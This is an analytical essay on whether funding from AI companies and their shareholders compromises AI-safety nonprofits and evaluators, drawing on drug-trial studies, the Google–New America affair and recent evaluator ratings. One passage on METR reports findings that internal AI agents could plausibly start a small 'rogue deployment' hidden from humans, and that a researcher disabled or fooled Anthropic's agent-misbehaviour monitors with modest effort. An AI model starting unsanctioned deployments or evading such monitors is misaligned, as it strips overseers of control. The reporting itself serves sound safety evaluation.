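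The argument is about whether the organisations could still oppose Anthropic if they needed to, so it does not depend on anyone being insincere or on Anthropic having done anything wrong. Most people would worry about a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs, even if the drugs worked and the scientists were honest.

Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy asks for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers, according to Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient. This means a reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares can still depend on donors who do.

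The sums could be large enough to matter. The Associated Press reports that the co-founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at Anthropic's initial public offering price. One per cent of that would be about three-fifths of the total the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so for now the argument is mostly a prediction.

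Organisations that want a pause or binding limits may lose out. Transformer predicts that PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable will probably receive little from Anthropic's staff, while groups doing evaluations, alignment research or practical policy work could do well. Karnofsky, who is influential at Anthropic, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, so he might be reluctant to support an application from PauseAI.

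Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her accusation is weak evidence because she leads the group that was refused money, and most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, not from Anthropic's staff. Its grantmakers may think that protests do little good, but their personal ties to Anthropic make it hard for an outsider to rule out her explanation. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, listed a $2.3 million grant to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, so it had no general objection to advocacy, but a list of grants doesn't include the applicants who were rejected.

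In one version of the argument, by about 2031 Anthropic's wealth would supply more than 40 per cent of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that had called for binding limits would have grown more slowly than the rest. The argument would be wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and the organisations' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic. These predictions are worth checking, but a group can also grow slowly because it is badly run or unpersuasive. A better test would compare donors with and without Anthropic shares who are equally worried about AI. If the shareholders gave much less to groups that want a pause, their financial interest would be a likely reason.

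Jaan Tallinn has a stake in Anthropic but gave money to PauseAI Global, which counts against the argument. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, lists speed limits on AI development, veto committees and off-switches among his funding priorities. But Tallinn is only one donor, and he is unusually committed to slowing AI down, so we cannot infer from his giving how several thousand employees will behave.

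People in AI safety still criticise Anthropic publicly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some prominent figures in the field openly broke with the company in the months before it listed its shares. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human involvement. One of them was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

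This is good evidence that Anthropic does not control opinion in the field, but weaker evidence about the effect of donations, because most of the money has yet to arrive and a protest needs very little funding. The quarrel could strengthen the selection effect, since employees may not want to fund people who picket their office.

Anthropic does fund some advocacy for regulation. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million for Public First Action, bringing its total to $40 million, and said that the group could not use either gift to influence elections. But Anthropic already favours the kind of safeguards that Public First Action promotes. A gift to a group demanding limits that Anthropic opposes would be much stronger evidence that its funding doesn't depend on agreement.

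### When one funder provides most of the money

Coefficient Giving is a much more important funder of AI-risk organisations today than Anthropic's staff. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it acknowledged that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, provided "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Its May 2026 recruitment post puts Good Ventures' AI grants for the year at about $1 billion. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts roughly $1.8 billion from all the main funders, so Coefficient's share would be about 56 per cent, down from about 72 per cent in 2025 ($400 million of some $550 million).

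These totals are rough because the bulletin relies partly on guesses and may count some money twice when one funder gives to another. Berger warned in March that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. If it stayed at $400 million and the other estimates held, Coefficient's share would be only about a third.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share of the total and adding up the squares. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. On the bulletin's figures, the field had the equivalent of 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and would have 2.7 in 2026. Part of this improvement comes from the $250 million that the bulletin expects the OpenAI Foundation to give, so the field is reducing its dependence on Coefficient partly by relying more on AI companies' stock.

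When one funder is this large, its mistakes affect nearly everyone. Coefficient admits that it was slow to recognise how much more useful technical safety work had become, and was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been supporting some. Good Ventures also does not fund some groups that Coefficient's staff would like to support, such as certain conservative organisations working on AI policy. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post from December 2024, lists other gaps. Most research on agent foundations, the basic theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell below the funder's standard. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want its money because they feared appearing to be influenced by an American organisation.

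Concentration also gives an organisation's second-largest donor surprising influence. Many of Coefficient's recipients want no single funder to provide most of their income. If a group limits Coefficient to half its budget, each extra dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Coefficient. A company grant of $1 million could therefore add $2 million to the group's budget, and the company would influence where Coefficient's money went as well as its own. In the earlier break-even example, by contrast, other donors would give less.

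### Several biased donors or one neutral one

No funder is neutral, which is a fair reply to anyone who objects only to company money. Coefficient and governments each have their own ideas of good work, and ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* describes how governments can also draw research away from normal academic practice. But company bias is more worrying, because an AI company profits from undervaluing the case for a pause, whereas a foundation that undervalues theory may be wrong but doesn't profit from the mistake.

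Several biased donors may serve the field better than one careful donor. Suppose a good funder wrongly rejects 30 per cent of worthwhile projects, and three worse funders each reject half of them. If the three make unrelated mistakes, a worthwhile project has only a 12.5 per cent chance of being rejected by all of them, so together they would miss fewer good projects than the good funder.

This calculation assumes that the donors' mistakes are unrelated. If all three donors own AI shares and dislike the idea of a pause for that reason, a group that wants a pause could be rejected by all three half the time, and would gain nothing from having three places to apply. Money from an AI company could greatly help a theorist whom Coefficient had turned down, because the company may have different tastes in theory, but it would probably help PauseAI much less.

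## Whether sponsors change findings, and whether readers believe them

A donor may influence which questions get studied without changing the findings. The best evidence on whether sponsors also change findings comes from medicine, because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* mentions hundreds of studies since the mid-1990s that look for the effects of industry money, often by comparing company-funded trials with others.

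### Drug trials

The best-known summary comes from Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. The ratios below show how many times as often the company-funded studies had each feature, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

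| Feature of the study | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

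If 50 of every 100 studies without company funding favoured the product in their conclusions, about 67 of every 100 company-funded studies would. The figure for harms is based on only four papers and is too uncertain to rely on.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between the company-funded studies and the others in how well they randomised patients or followed them up. The company-funded studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader checking for the usual flaws would have found nothing to explain their more favourable results. An AI evaluator therefore can't answer worries about its funding just by pointing to its careful methods.

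These ratios don't prove that the money caused the difference, because a company may pay for trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies do test more effective drugs, and that they also pick weaker drugs to compare them with. To avoid both problems, she looked at trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different sponsors had tested exactly the same drugs against each other. Wyeth, for example, was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. In three trials with other funding, Effexor did better only once.

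Across all the drugs, effectiveness appeared 49 per cent higher when a drug's own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Selective publication could explain most of this gap, since sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. The gap was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, but Oostrom notes that other medical practices were changing at the same time.

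*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) reports a more reassuring result. The team, which included Andreas Lundh, who led the Cochrane review, pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of the benefit a trial reported. The studies based only on whether a trial had commercial money showed no exaggeration. Those based on whether the funder was likely to have influenced the trial suggested that such influence exaggerated benefits by about 12 per cent, with a plausible range of 3 to 21.

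The team planned this breakdown in advance but still wants others to confirm it. If they do, a funder's power over design, analysis and reporting matters more than the money itself. That would be reassuring for an AI-risk organisation that can keep a donor from influencing its work.

*Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026) goes further and argues that industry influence is not a distinct form of bias, partly because nobody has identified a clear mechanism. This seems too strong, given that Oostrom traced most of the gap in her data to selective publication. Roig-Loscertales could reply that unsponsored researchers can publish selectively too. That may be a fair point about definitions, but readers of a sponsored trial still get an overly favourable impression of the drug.

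### Misleading readers without false data

Companies sometimes misreport their data. In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from a GlaxoSmithKline trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. The original article had described the drug as effective, but Le Noury's team found that it worked no better than a placebo and could cause serious harm. Sponsors can also mislead readers in much less extreme ways.

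Sponsors can change findings by choosing a flattering comparison. A new drug looks better beside a placebo than beside the best existing treatment, and an AI company could similarly ask an evaluator to compare its new model with its previous one instead of with a safer competitor. The choice of measure matters too. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many tests meant to measure AI systems' harmlessness reflected their general ability. If a company paid for a test like that, its safety scores could rise with each more capable model, even if the models were no safer.

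Selective publication can mislead even when every published study is accurate. Suppose a company runs ten honest trials of a useless drug. About five will favour the drug by luck, and if the company publishes only those five, doctors will see five sound trials and draw the wrong conclusion. AI companies also withhold information about some failures. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Microsoft's silence concerned its own product, but an outside evaluator could leave a similar gap if it let a funder decide which tests to publish.

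Authors also have some freedom in wording their conclusions. In the Cochrane review, conclusions agreed with results less often in company-funded studies than in other studies. Suppose an evaluator spends a week trying to get a model to help design a biological weapon, and fails. The evaluator could write that the model lacks the ability, or that a week of testing did not reveal it. The first conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, and it is much more useful to the company selling the model.

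Review articles leave even more to the author's judgement, because the author decides which studies to include and how much weight each deserves. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews of much the same research. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. They controlled for each article's quality, topic, date and peer review status, and none of these explained the difference.

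Tobacco companies probably sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, so the figures don't show how many of them changed their views because of the money. That matters when judging the scientists, but much less to a reader who wants to know whether passive smoking is harmful, because reviews by authors with industry ties were a poor guide either way.

### Which AI-risk work resembles a drug trial

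The sponsor of a drug trial often sells the drug being tested. The closest match in AI is a model evaluation that the model's developer helps pay for. Ratings of companies' safety practices, such as SaferAI's, are similar because a company would like to rank above its competitors.

AI evaluators probably have more room for bias than people who run drug trials. Drug trials of the kind Oostrom studied use random assignment and standard measures of success, and many have had to be registered in advance since 2005. AI evaluators have fewer settled rules. They choose the tasks, decide how hard to test the model and judge how bad a result must be to count as alarming.

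However, checking an evaluation of a released model is much easier than repeating a drug trial. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage trial at $35 million, whereas a skilled researcher can often test a released model for a tiny fraction of that. An evaluator that rated a released model too favourably would risk being caught within days. Outsiders can't run the same check on an unreleased model, or on a judgement that depends on confidential documents.

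An AI company's preferred result is also less obvious than a drug company's. A drug company wants its drug to look safe and effective, but an AI company might welcome an evaluator's finding that its model is alarmingly good at hacking, since customers pay for capable models and the finding may support rules the company already favours. Readers who suspect bias only when results are reassuring could miss this.

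Policy papers are more like the reviews of passive smoking, because their authors select and weigh other people's evidence, often on a question that affects the donor's business, such as whether a proposed law is worth its cost. Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison of technology firms with tobacco companies is most useful for papers of this kind.

The evidence from medicine applies poorly to theory groups and training programmes. A theory group has no product to test. A training programme can teach a slanted course, but it doesn't usually publish findings that anyone would use to decide whether a model is safe.

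### What researchers have measured in AI

No study appears to have tested whether company funding changes the findings of AI-risk organisations. The available figures mostly measure how close researchers are to companies. Hagendorff and Meding found that the share of machine learning papers with both academic and company authors grew by about 3.6 percentage points a year between 2015 and 2019, while the purely academic share fell by about 2.9 points a year. Company papers also took up fashionable topics about two years before academic papers did. They were no less likely than academic papers to discuss the social impact of the work.

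For that last result, Hagendorff and Meding identified papers on social impact by searching for keywords, and a paper can mention the subject without finding anything awkward for the company. They also sorted papers by the employers the authors listed, so they would have counted a professor who left out a part-time job at Google as purely academic. They didn't examine whether company-funded authors reached more favourable results.

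The medical comparisons would be hard to repeat in AI because so few papers disclose their funding. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* had the same problem when comparing reviews of artificially sweetened drinks. The researchers ran a second analysis that left out every review with no funding disclosure, because industry might have funded some of them. If Hagendorff and Meding had kept only papers with a conflict-of-interest statement, they would have had just three left.

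AI evaluators are also few, and some that take no company cash use free tokens from the companies they assess, so it is hard to put together a group with no company support. Oostrom's approach is probably the most promising. If several evaluators with different funders tested the same model for the same danger, researchers could check whether those funded by the developer were more lenient. Researchers would need many such cases, and the evaluators would have to publish their unfavourable results too.

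### How much readers discount sponsored findings

Readers may trust a finding less if a company funded it, even if the money didn't change the finding. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) had 269 doctors judge short summaries of imaginary drug trials, some rigorous and some weak. They randomly labelled each summary as having drug company funding, US government funding or no stated funding.

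The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But the odds that they would prescribe it were only about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had. Company funding reduced their willingness to prescribe about as much for rigorous trials as for weak ones. If half the doctors would prescribe a drug after a government-funded trial, these odds imply that about 34 per cent would after an identical company-funded one, a fall of roughly a third. If 90 per cent would prescribe it after the government-funded trial, about 82 per cent would after the company-funded one, a fall of less than a tenth.

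In the earlier break-even example, a $1 million gift stopped being worthwhile once an evaluator lost more than about 15 per cent of its credibility. A discount like the doctors' could easily cancel the benefit, although readers who already trusted the evaluator might not discount its work that much. The doctors were also responding to a label in an experiment. Oostrom notes that research on actual prescribing has not separated trials by funder, so nobody knows how much doctors discount sponsored trials in practice.

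Nejstgaard and colleagues' results suggest that strict rules on company money might protect an organisation's findings. But the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment discounted company-funded trials even when the methods were excellent. Readers may also discount a careful evaluator's work, because they can see the company's name at once and the safeguards take longer to explain.

An AI-risk organisation that discloses its funding can't assume that readers will adjust for it by the right amount. Hagendorff and Meding describe research in which people did not discount a biased adviser's claims enough after learning about the conflict of interest, and sometimes trusted the adviser more. Some advisers exaggerated more after disclosing, apparently because they felt they had given fair warning. The organisation should still name its funders, since the reaction would probably be worse if outsiders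 found out later, as Epoch AI discovered with a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had paid for.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 17 people who work on AI safety and ethics, and three questioned the rigour or neutrality of industry research. One, a manager at a nonprofit, complained that companies have "business incentives" to make their models seem extremely robust. The three were talking about research that companies produce themselves. Interviews with 17 volunteers can't show how common the view is, and none of the interviewees compared the same finding under different funders, as Kesselheim's doctors in effect did.

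### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, apps and other media for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test AI products that children use. The Institute focuses on harm to children rather than wider catastrophes, but it is a prominent example of an evaluator that takes money from the industry it tests. Its budget is $20 million a year, according to a CNN story carried by the television station KRDO.

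When it announced the launch of the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media (2026) listed Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as "industry-related" funders, alongside several investors and the Walton Family Foundation. The Institute has since added others on its website, including the Hewlett Foundation, and states that some funders make products it tests. Neither document lists how much each funder gives, so an outsider can't tell whether the Institute could afford to lose one.

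Both documents promise that the Institute alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and that it has complete editorial independence. Current employees and affiliates of its funders may not join its board of advisers. Former employees of AI companies may, and one adviser, John Giannandrea, used to run AI at Apple and before that at Google. That seems reasonable, since a board without anyone who had built AI products would know less about them.

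The technology blogger John Gruber was "skeptical about the foxes funding the henhouse inspector", according to PulseAugur's *AI Safety Institute Faces Conflict of Interest Concerns*. In the same post, Gruber (2026) also dismissed the record of Bruce Reed, a Common Sense colleague who had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. This was one writer's immediate reaction, months before the Institute published its harshest verdict on a funder's product.

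Technology companies have a commercial reason to pay for testing they don't control. In *What is AI doing to our kids*, Geoffrey Fowler, a former newspaper columnist who is now the Institute's head of public engagement, warned that the companies might not like what the Institute reports about their products. He added that many families and teachers would keep rejecting AI unless independent testing gave them grounds for trust. If he is right, the companies could lose some customers to bad reviews and still gain overall, provided that parents believe the good reviews.

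In October the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to pause marketing of its version for teenagers. The Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched that version. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert reached the parents. Other protections worked, such as the refusal of explicit sexual role-play.

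OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relies on a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's link to a funder evidently did not stop the Institute from publishing or the press from noticing. Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026) covered the rating for Axios, and ABC News called Common Sense a "watchdog group" in the headline of *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

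The table compares this rating with others from the Institute and its parent. The earlier ratings come from Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, and the Google Search rating comes from a July announcement by Common Sense Media (2026).

| Product | Its maker's link to a funder | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic is a funder | Moderate risk |
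| ChatGPT-5 | The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI | High risk |
| ChatGPT for Teens | The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI | Unacceptable risk |
| Google's Gemini for schools | None listed | High risk |
| AI answers in Google Search | None listed | Unacceptable risk |
| Grok, from xAI | None listed | Unacceptable risk |

These ratings show no sign that funders as a group get gentler treatment. Anthropic's product has the best rating, which could suggest leniency, but SaferAI also ranks Anthropic first, and Claude may carry less risk. Common Sense has also criticised Claude before: in November 2025, before the Institute existed, Common Sense Media (2025) named it among four chatbots that were unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. Six ratings of six different products are far too few to tell whether the tester was lenient or the product was safer.

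Common Sense Media and OpenAI also jointly backed a California ballot measure on children and AI, instead of putting competing measures to voters, and Common Sense welcomed OpenAI's "full support". This alliance might have given Common Sense a reason to treat the company leniently. The October rating suggests that Common Sense didn't, at least on that occasion.

### When criticism of a funder counts for more

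The October rating may even have been more convincing because the OpenAI Foundation helps to pay for the Institute. People tend to believe someone who speaks against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. No one seems to have run a similar experiment with AI evaluators, but invented numbers can illustrate the logic.

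Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An evaluator with no company money gives the right verdict 90 per cent of the time. A second evaluator takes money from the developer and leans towards leniency, condemning 60 per cent of unsafe models and only 2 per cent of safe ones. A reader who knew these rates should draw the following conclusions.

| Verdict | Chance it is right, with no company money | Chance it is right, with the developer's money |
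|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 90% | 97% |
| "Safe" | 90% | 71% |

The lenient evaluator almost never fails a safe model, so a failing verdict from it is strong evidence that the model is unsafe. But it also passes 40 per cent of the unsafe models, four times as many as the other evaluator, which makes its favourable verdicts much weaker evidence. This hurts the developer too, because a favourable verdict from an evaluator it pays does little to reassure customers.

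If the company's money has no effect on the evaluator, the two columns should be identical, and criticism from the funded evaluator deserves no extra weight. But readers seldom know the true rates. They may wrongly suspect the evaluator of leniency and so give its criticism extra weight, but they will then also give its favourable findings too little.

The advantage also disappears when the evaluator criticises one of the funder's competitors. If an evaluator funded by OpenAI published a harsh report on Google, the report would look convenient for OpenAI even if it was accurate. The Youth AI Safety Institute has money linked to two rivals, so a reader could dismiss its rating of ChatGPT as a favour to Anthropic. Taking money from several competing companies makes it harder for any one of them to sway the evaluator, but it also lets a determined sceptic find a funder who benefits from almost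 any verdict.

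## How dependence on a company can silence criticism or end the money

If an AI-risk organisation criticises a funder's product, the funder can stop giving the next year. The organisation's leaders know this before they publish, and it may deter them from criticising the company. A company can also withdraw access to its models and confidential information, which an evaluator may need. Even a nonprofit that has never dealt with the company may depend on its share price if the nonprofit's donors hold shares.

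### Google and New America

The best-known dispute over a technology company's money involves New America, a Washington think tank. Eric Schmidt, later Google's chief executive, was a founding board member and chaired it until 2016. By 2017 Google and the Schmidt family's foundation had given it $21 million, according to The Hill's *Google critic fired from think tank funded by company*. New America's Open Markets programme, led by Barry Lynn, studied monopolies and had become increasingly critical of Google and Amazon.

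In June 2016 Open Markets was about to hold a conference where Senator Elizabeth Warren would speak on the dangers of monopoly. New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, who was due to meet Google's top lobbyist, emailed Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and that he was "imperiling funding for others". Lynn had already told her that his team did not normally warn outside companies about its events, and that the co-sponsor had invited Google employees to join a panel. New America later released Slaughter's emails but not Lynn's replies, which The Intercept (2017) obtained.

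A year later the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Open Markets posted a statement of about 150 words applauding the fine. The New York Times reported that Schmidt told Slaughter he was displeased, and the statement disappeared from New America's website for a few hours. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. Lynn took the story to the Times, and New America dismissed him on the day it appeared, 30 August 2017.

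Lynn believed he had lost his job for criticising Google, and told Slaughter in an email that summer that he had understood their conversation that way. New America (2017) published Slaughter's reply to the Times, in which she called the implication that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false". She blamed Lynn's repeated refusal to meet the institution's standards of openness and collegiality, and pointed out that Google had known Open Markets' views for years. Google said that it respected the independence and personnel decisions of the groups it funded.

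In a longer explanation, which the economist Brad DeLong excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Slaughter wrote that grants paid New America's researchers, so it had to maintain relationships with donors. She said New America took the statement down because she had wanted to see it before it went out and to warn Google that it was coming. Her executive vice-president had given the Times a different reason, "an unintentional internal issue". DeLong could not see why, if Lynn's conduct was the problem, Slaughter would send Lynn's young colleagues away with him.

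The released emails are between Slaughter and Lynn, so they can't show whether Google asked for anything, or what. They do show that a year before the fine, the head of the institution was weighing an event critical of Google against the risk to other people's grants. A recipient's concern about losing money can therefore discourage criticism without any threat from the company.

Google had this effect without being a dominant donor. All companies together provided 12 per cent of New America's revenue in 2016, up from 5 per cent in 2014 (Cohen, 2018, *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*). The $21 million averages under $1.2 million a year over 18 years, or about 3 per cent of New America's 2016 revenue of $38 million. Recent gifts may have been larger, but the average is far below the 10 or 15 per cent at which financial auditors start to worry about one client. New America was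 also short of money. It had no endowment and, going into 2017, forecast an $11 million fall in its net assets.

Some evidence supports New America. Its board hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people. Most of the employees he interviewed trusted New America's intellectual independence and did not blame a funder for Lynn's departure. Raicu's *A Debate About Google and Its Critics* recounts that 25 current and former fellows criticised how New America had handled the affair, but wrote that no donor or manager had ever tried to influence their own work. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google controlled New America. It fits better with a narrower problem, in which Lynn lacked the freedom of colleagues whose work didn't touch Google.

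New America then began publishing how much each donor gave and for what purpose. Slaughter and Lynn had fought over whether staff had to warn donors about work the donors might dislike. New America chose not to adopt a policy on this, so staff still had to guess whether a warning was expected.

### Why self-censorship leaves little trace

Warren first planned to give her speech at New America's annual conference in May 2016. Even Lynn, who is known for standing up to a donor, discouraged this because it might cause discomfort at a high level, according to his emails. She spoke at the smaller event in June instead. The public knows this only because Lynn later fell out with his employer and a journalist obtained the emails.

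Most decisions of this kind produce no correspondence. A researcher drops a topic before proposing it, or a manager asks for one more review and the opportunity passes. Each decision has an innocent explanation, which is often the true one, and even the people involved may not know how much the donor influenced them. The fellows' letter illustrates the difficulty, because a writer who has learned to avoid the donors' business will report no pressure from them, just as an entirely free writer will.

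The prospect of money can have the same effect. While Steve LeVine, a New America fellow, was investigating the battery company Sakti3, Sakti3's chief executive telephoned Slaughter to suggest funding New America and, according to Cohen, to voice concerns about LeVine's reporting. Slaughter passed the objections on to LeVine's editor, and later apologised to LeVine for interfering. Many AI-risk organisations are now in a similar position with Anthropic's staff, most of whose shares are locked up until spring 2027. Until then, a nonprofit that hopes for a gift from them has a reason to soften its criticism of the company.

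People who leave an organisation could describe what it avoided, but they may have agreed not to. Cohen reports that New America's severance packages, which few people can afford to refuse, included promises not to disclose or disparage. Slaughter offered Lynn two months to move his programme out quietly, with an agreed account of the reasons and no disparagement on either side. If he had accepted, Open Markets would have left with a friendly announcement and nobody outside would have heard about the dispute. Because agreements like these can keep disputes private, one public scandal is weak evidence of how common they are.

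Outsiders can look for indirect signs, such as whether an organisation still names a company's products after taking its money. If the organisation publishes its research plan before the grant arrives, anyone can see whether a project was later dropped. A dropped project is weak evidence at best, because research plans change for many reasons, but it is better evidence than what staff say when asked whether they feel free.

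### Access to models and information

METR refuses cash from AI companies, yet it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It still depends on AI companies for access to models they have not released.

METR needed that for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used the models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating.

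The Frontier Risk Report acknowledges that METR needs good relations with the companies to do this work. The terms also allowed a company to leave the exercise without public notice. This is sensible in one respect, because a company might never join if leaving later would look like an admission of fault. But it can also mislead readers. Suppose five companies join, and the one with the worst safeguards leaves before publication. Everything METR writes about the other four could be accurate, and the industry would still look safer than it is. Selective publication of drug trials misleads readers in the same way. There is no public sign that any company left METR's exercise, but a silent exit would not produce one.

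METR's own secrecy rules, which exist to prevent leaks, would make a departure even harder to notice. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename. Most of their colleagues might not know that an engagement had started or ended.

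So far, access has not stopped METR from publishing criticism. As part of the same exercise, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software monitors meant to detect severe misbehaviour by AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, and METR published the result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

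The terms of that review were also better for readers than a reviewer quietly withdrawing. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it, so readers could at least learn of a gap. These rights are of little use, though, if a company declines the next review.

METR's past work gives some idea of what it could do without the companies' help. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models since March 2023, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems that anyone can download. If the American companies shut METR out, it could still test what they sell to the public, but it would learn about a dangerous internal model no earlier than everyone else.

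An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on that company for access to its models. Anthropic's condition that evaluators should not depend operationally on the company they assess would, taken literally, rule out anyone who needs that company's permission to see an unreleased model. Even the assessors who now work inside companies are there by invitation, and Mowshowitz noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to sign its agreements with them. A legal right of access would do more for an evaluator's independence than any policy on donations.

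### Free services and borrowed staff

Free tokens can become part of an organisation's daily work. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Elizabeth Barnes listed free model access among the reasons METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She wrote that several companies provided it even when METR was not evaluating one of their models.

A nonprofit that gets free tokens from an AI company can limit its dependence by keeping enough cash to buy them. If it uses $50,000 worth a month, $300,000 would cover six months, which is enough time to move some of the work to another company's model.

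Companies also lend staff to AI-risk organisations. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its technical work, including its method for rating AI companies. SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. An insider's knowledge could well improve the ratings, and SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times. But a competitor without a seat on the board could fairly object that a company SaferAI rates helps to decide how the ratings work.

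An engineer lent by a company may help a nonprofit more than an adviser would, but may also be harder to give up. The company pays the engineer's salary and can recall them when it gets busy, and the engineer returns knowing about the nonprofit's unpublished work. The fellows Anthropic is paying for at 400 or more nonprofits will raise the same problem on a larger scale. A host that has rebuilt its systems around a fellow and free use of Claude will have to pay for both or do without them when the support ends. Most of these hosts have no reason to criticise an AI company, so they are more likely to face a budget gap than to be silenced.

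### When donors' money follows AI shares

An organisation that turns down cash, tokens and staff from technology companies can still lose funding if its donors hold AI shares. Promised money vanished quickly when FTX collapsed, and an ordinary fall in the market could have a similar effect without any fraud.

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, lost 5.5 per cent in a day. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and slower construction of data centres. The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. Anthropic listed its shares during this decline, and on 20 November they still closed above the offer price. No one has yet reported a nonprofit losing a grant because of the decline. But many of the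 gifts that AI-risk organisations are hoping for have not been made yet, and the wealth behind them could shrink as quickly as the value of chip makers' shares did.

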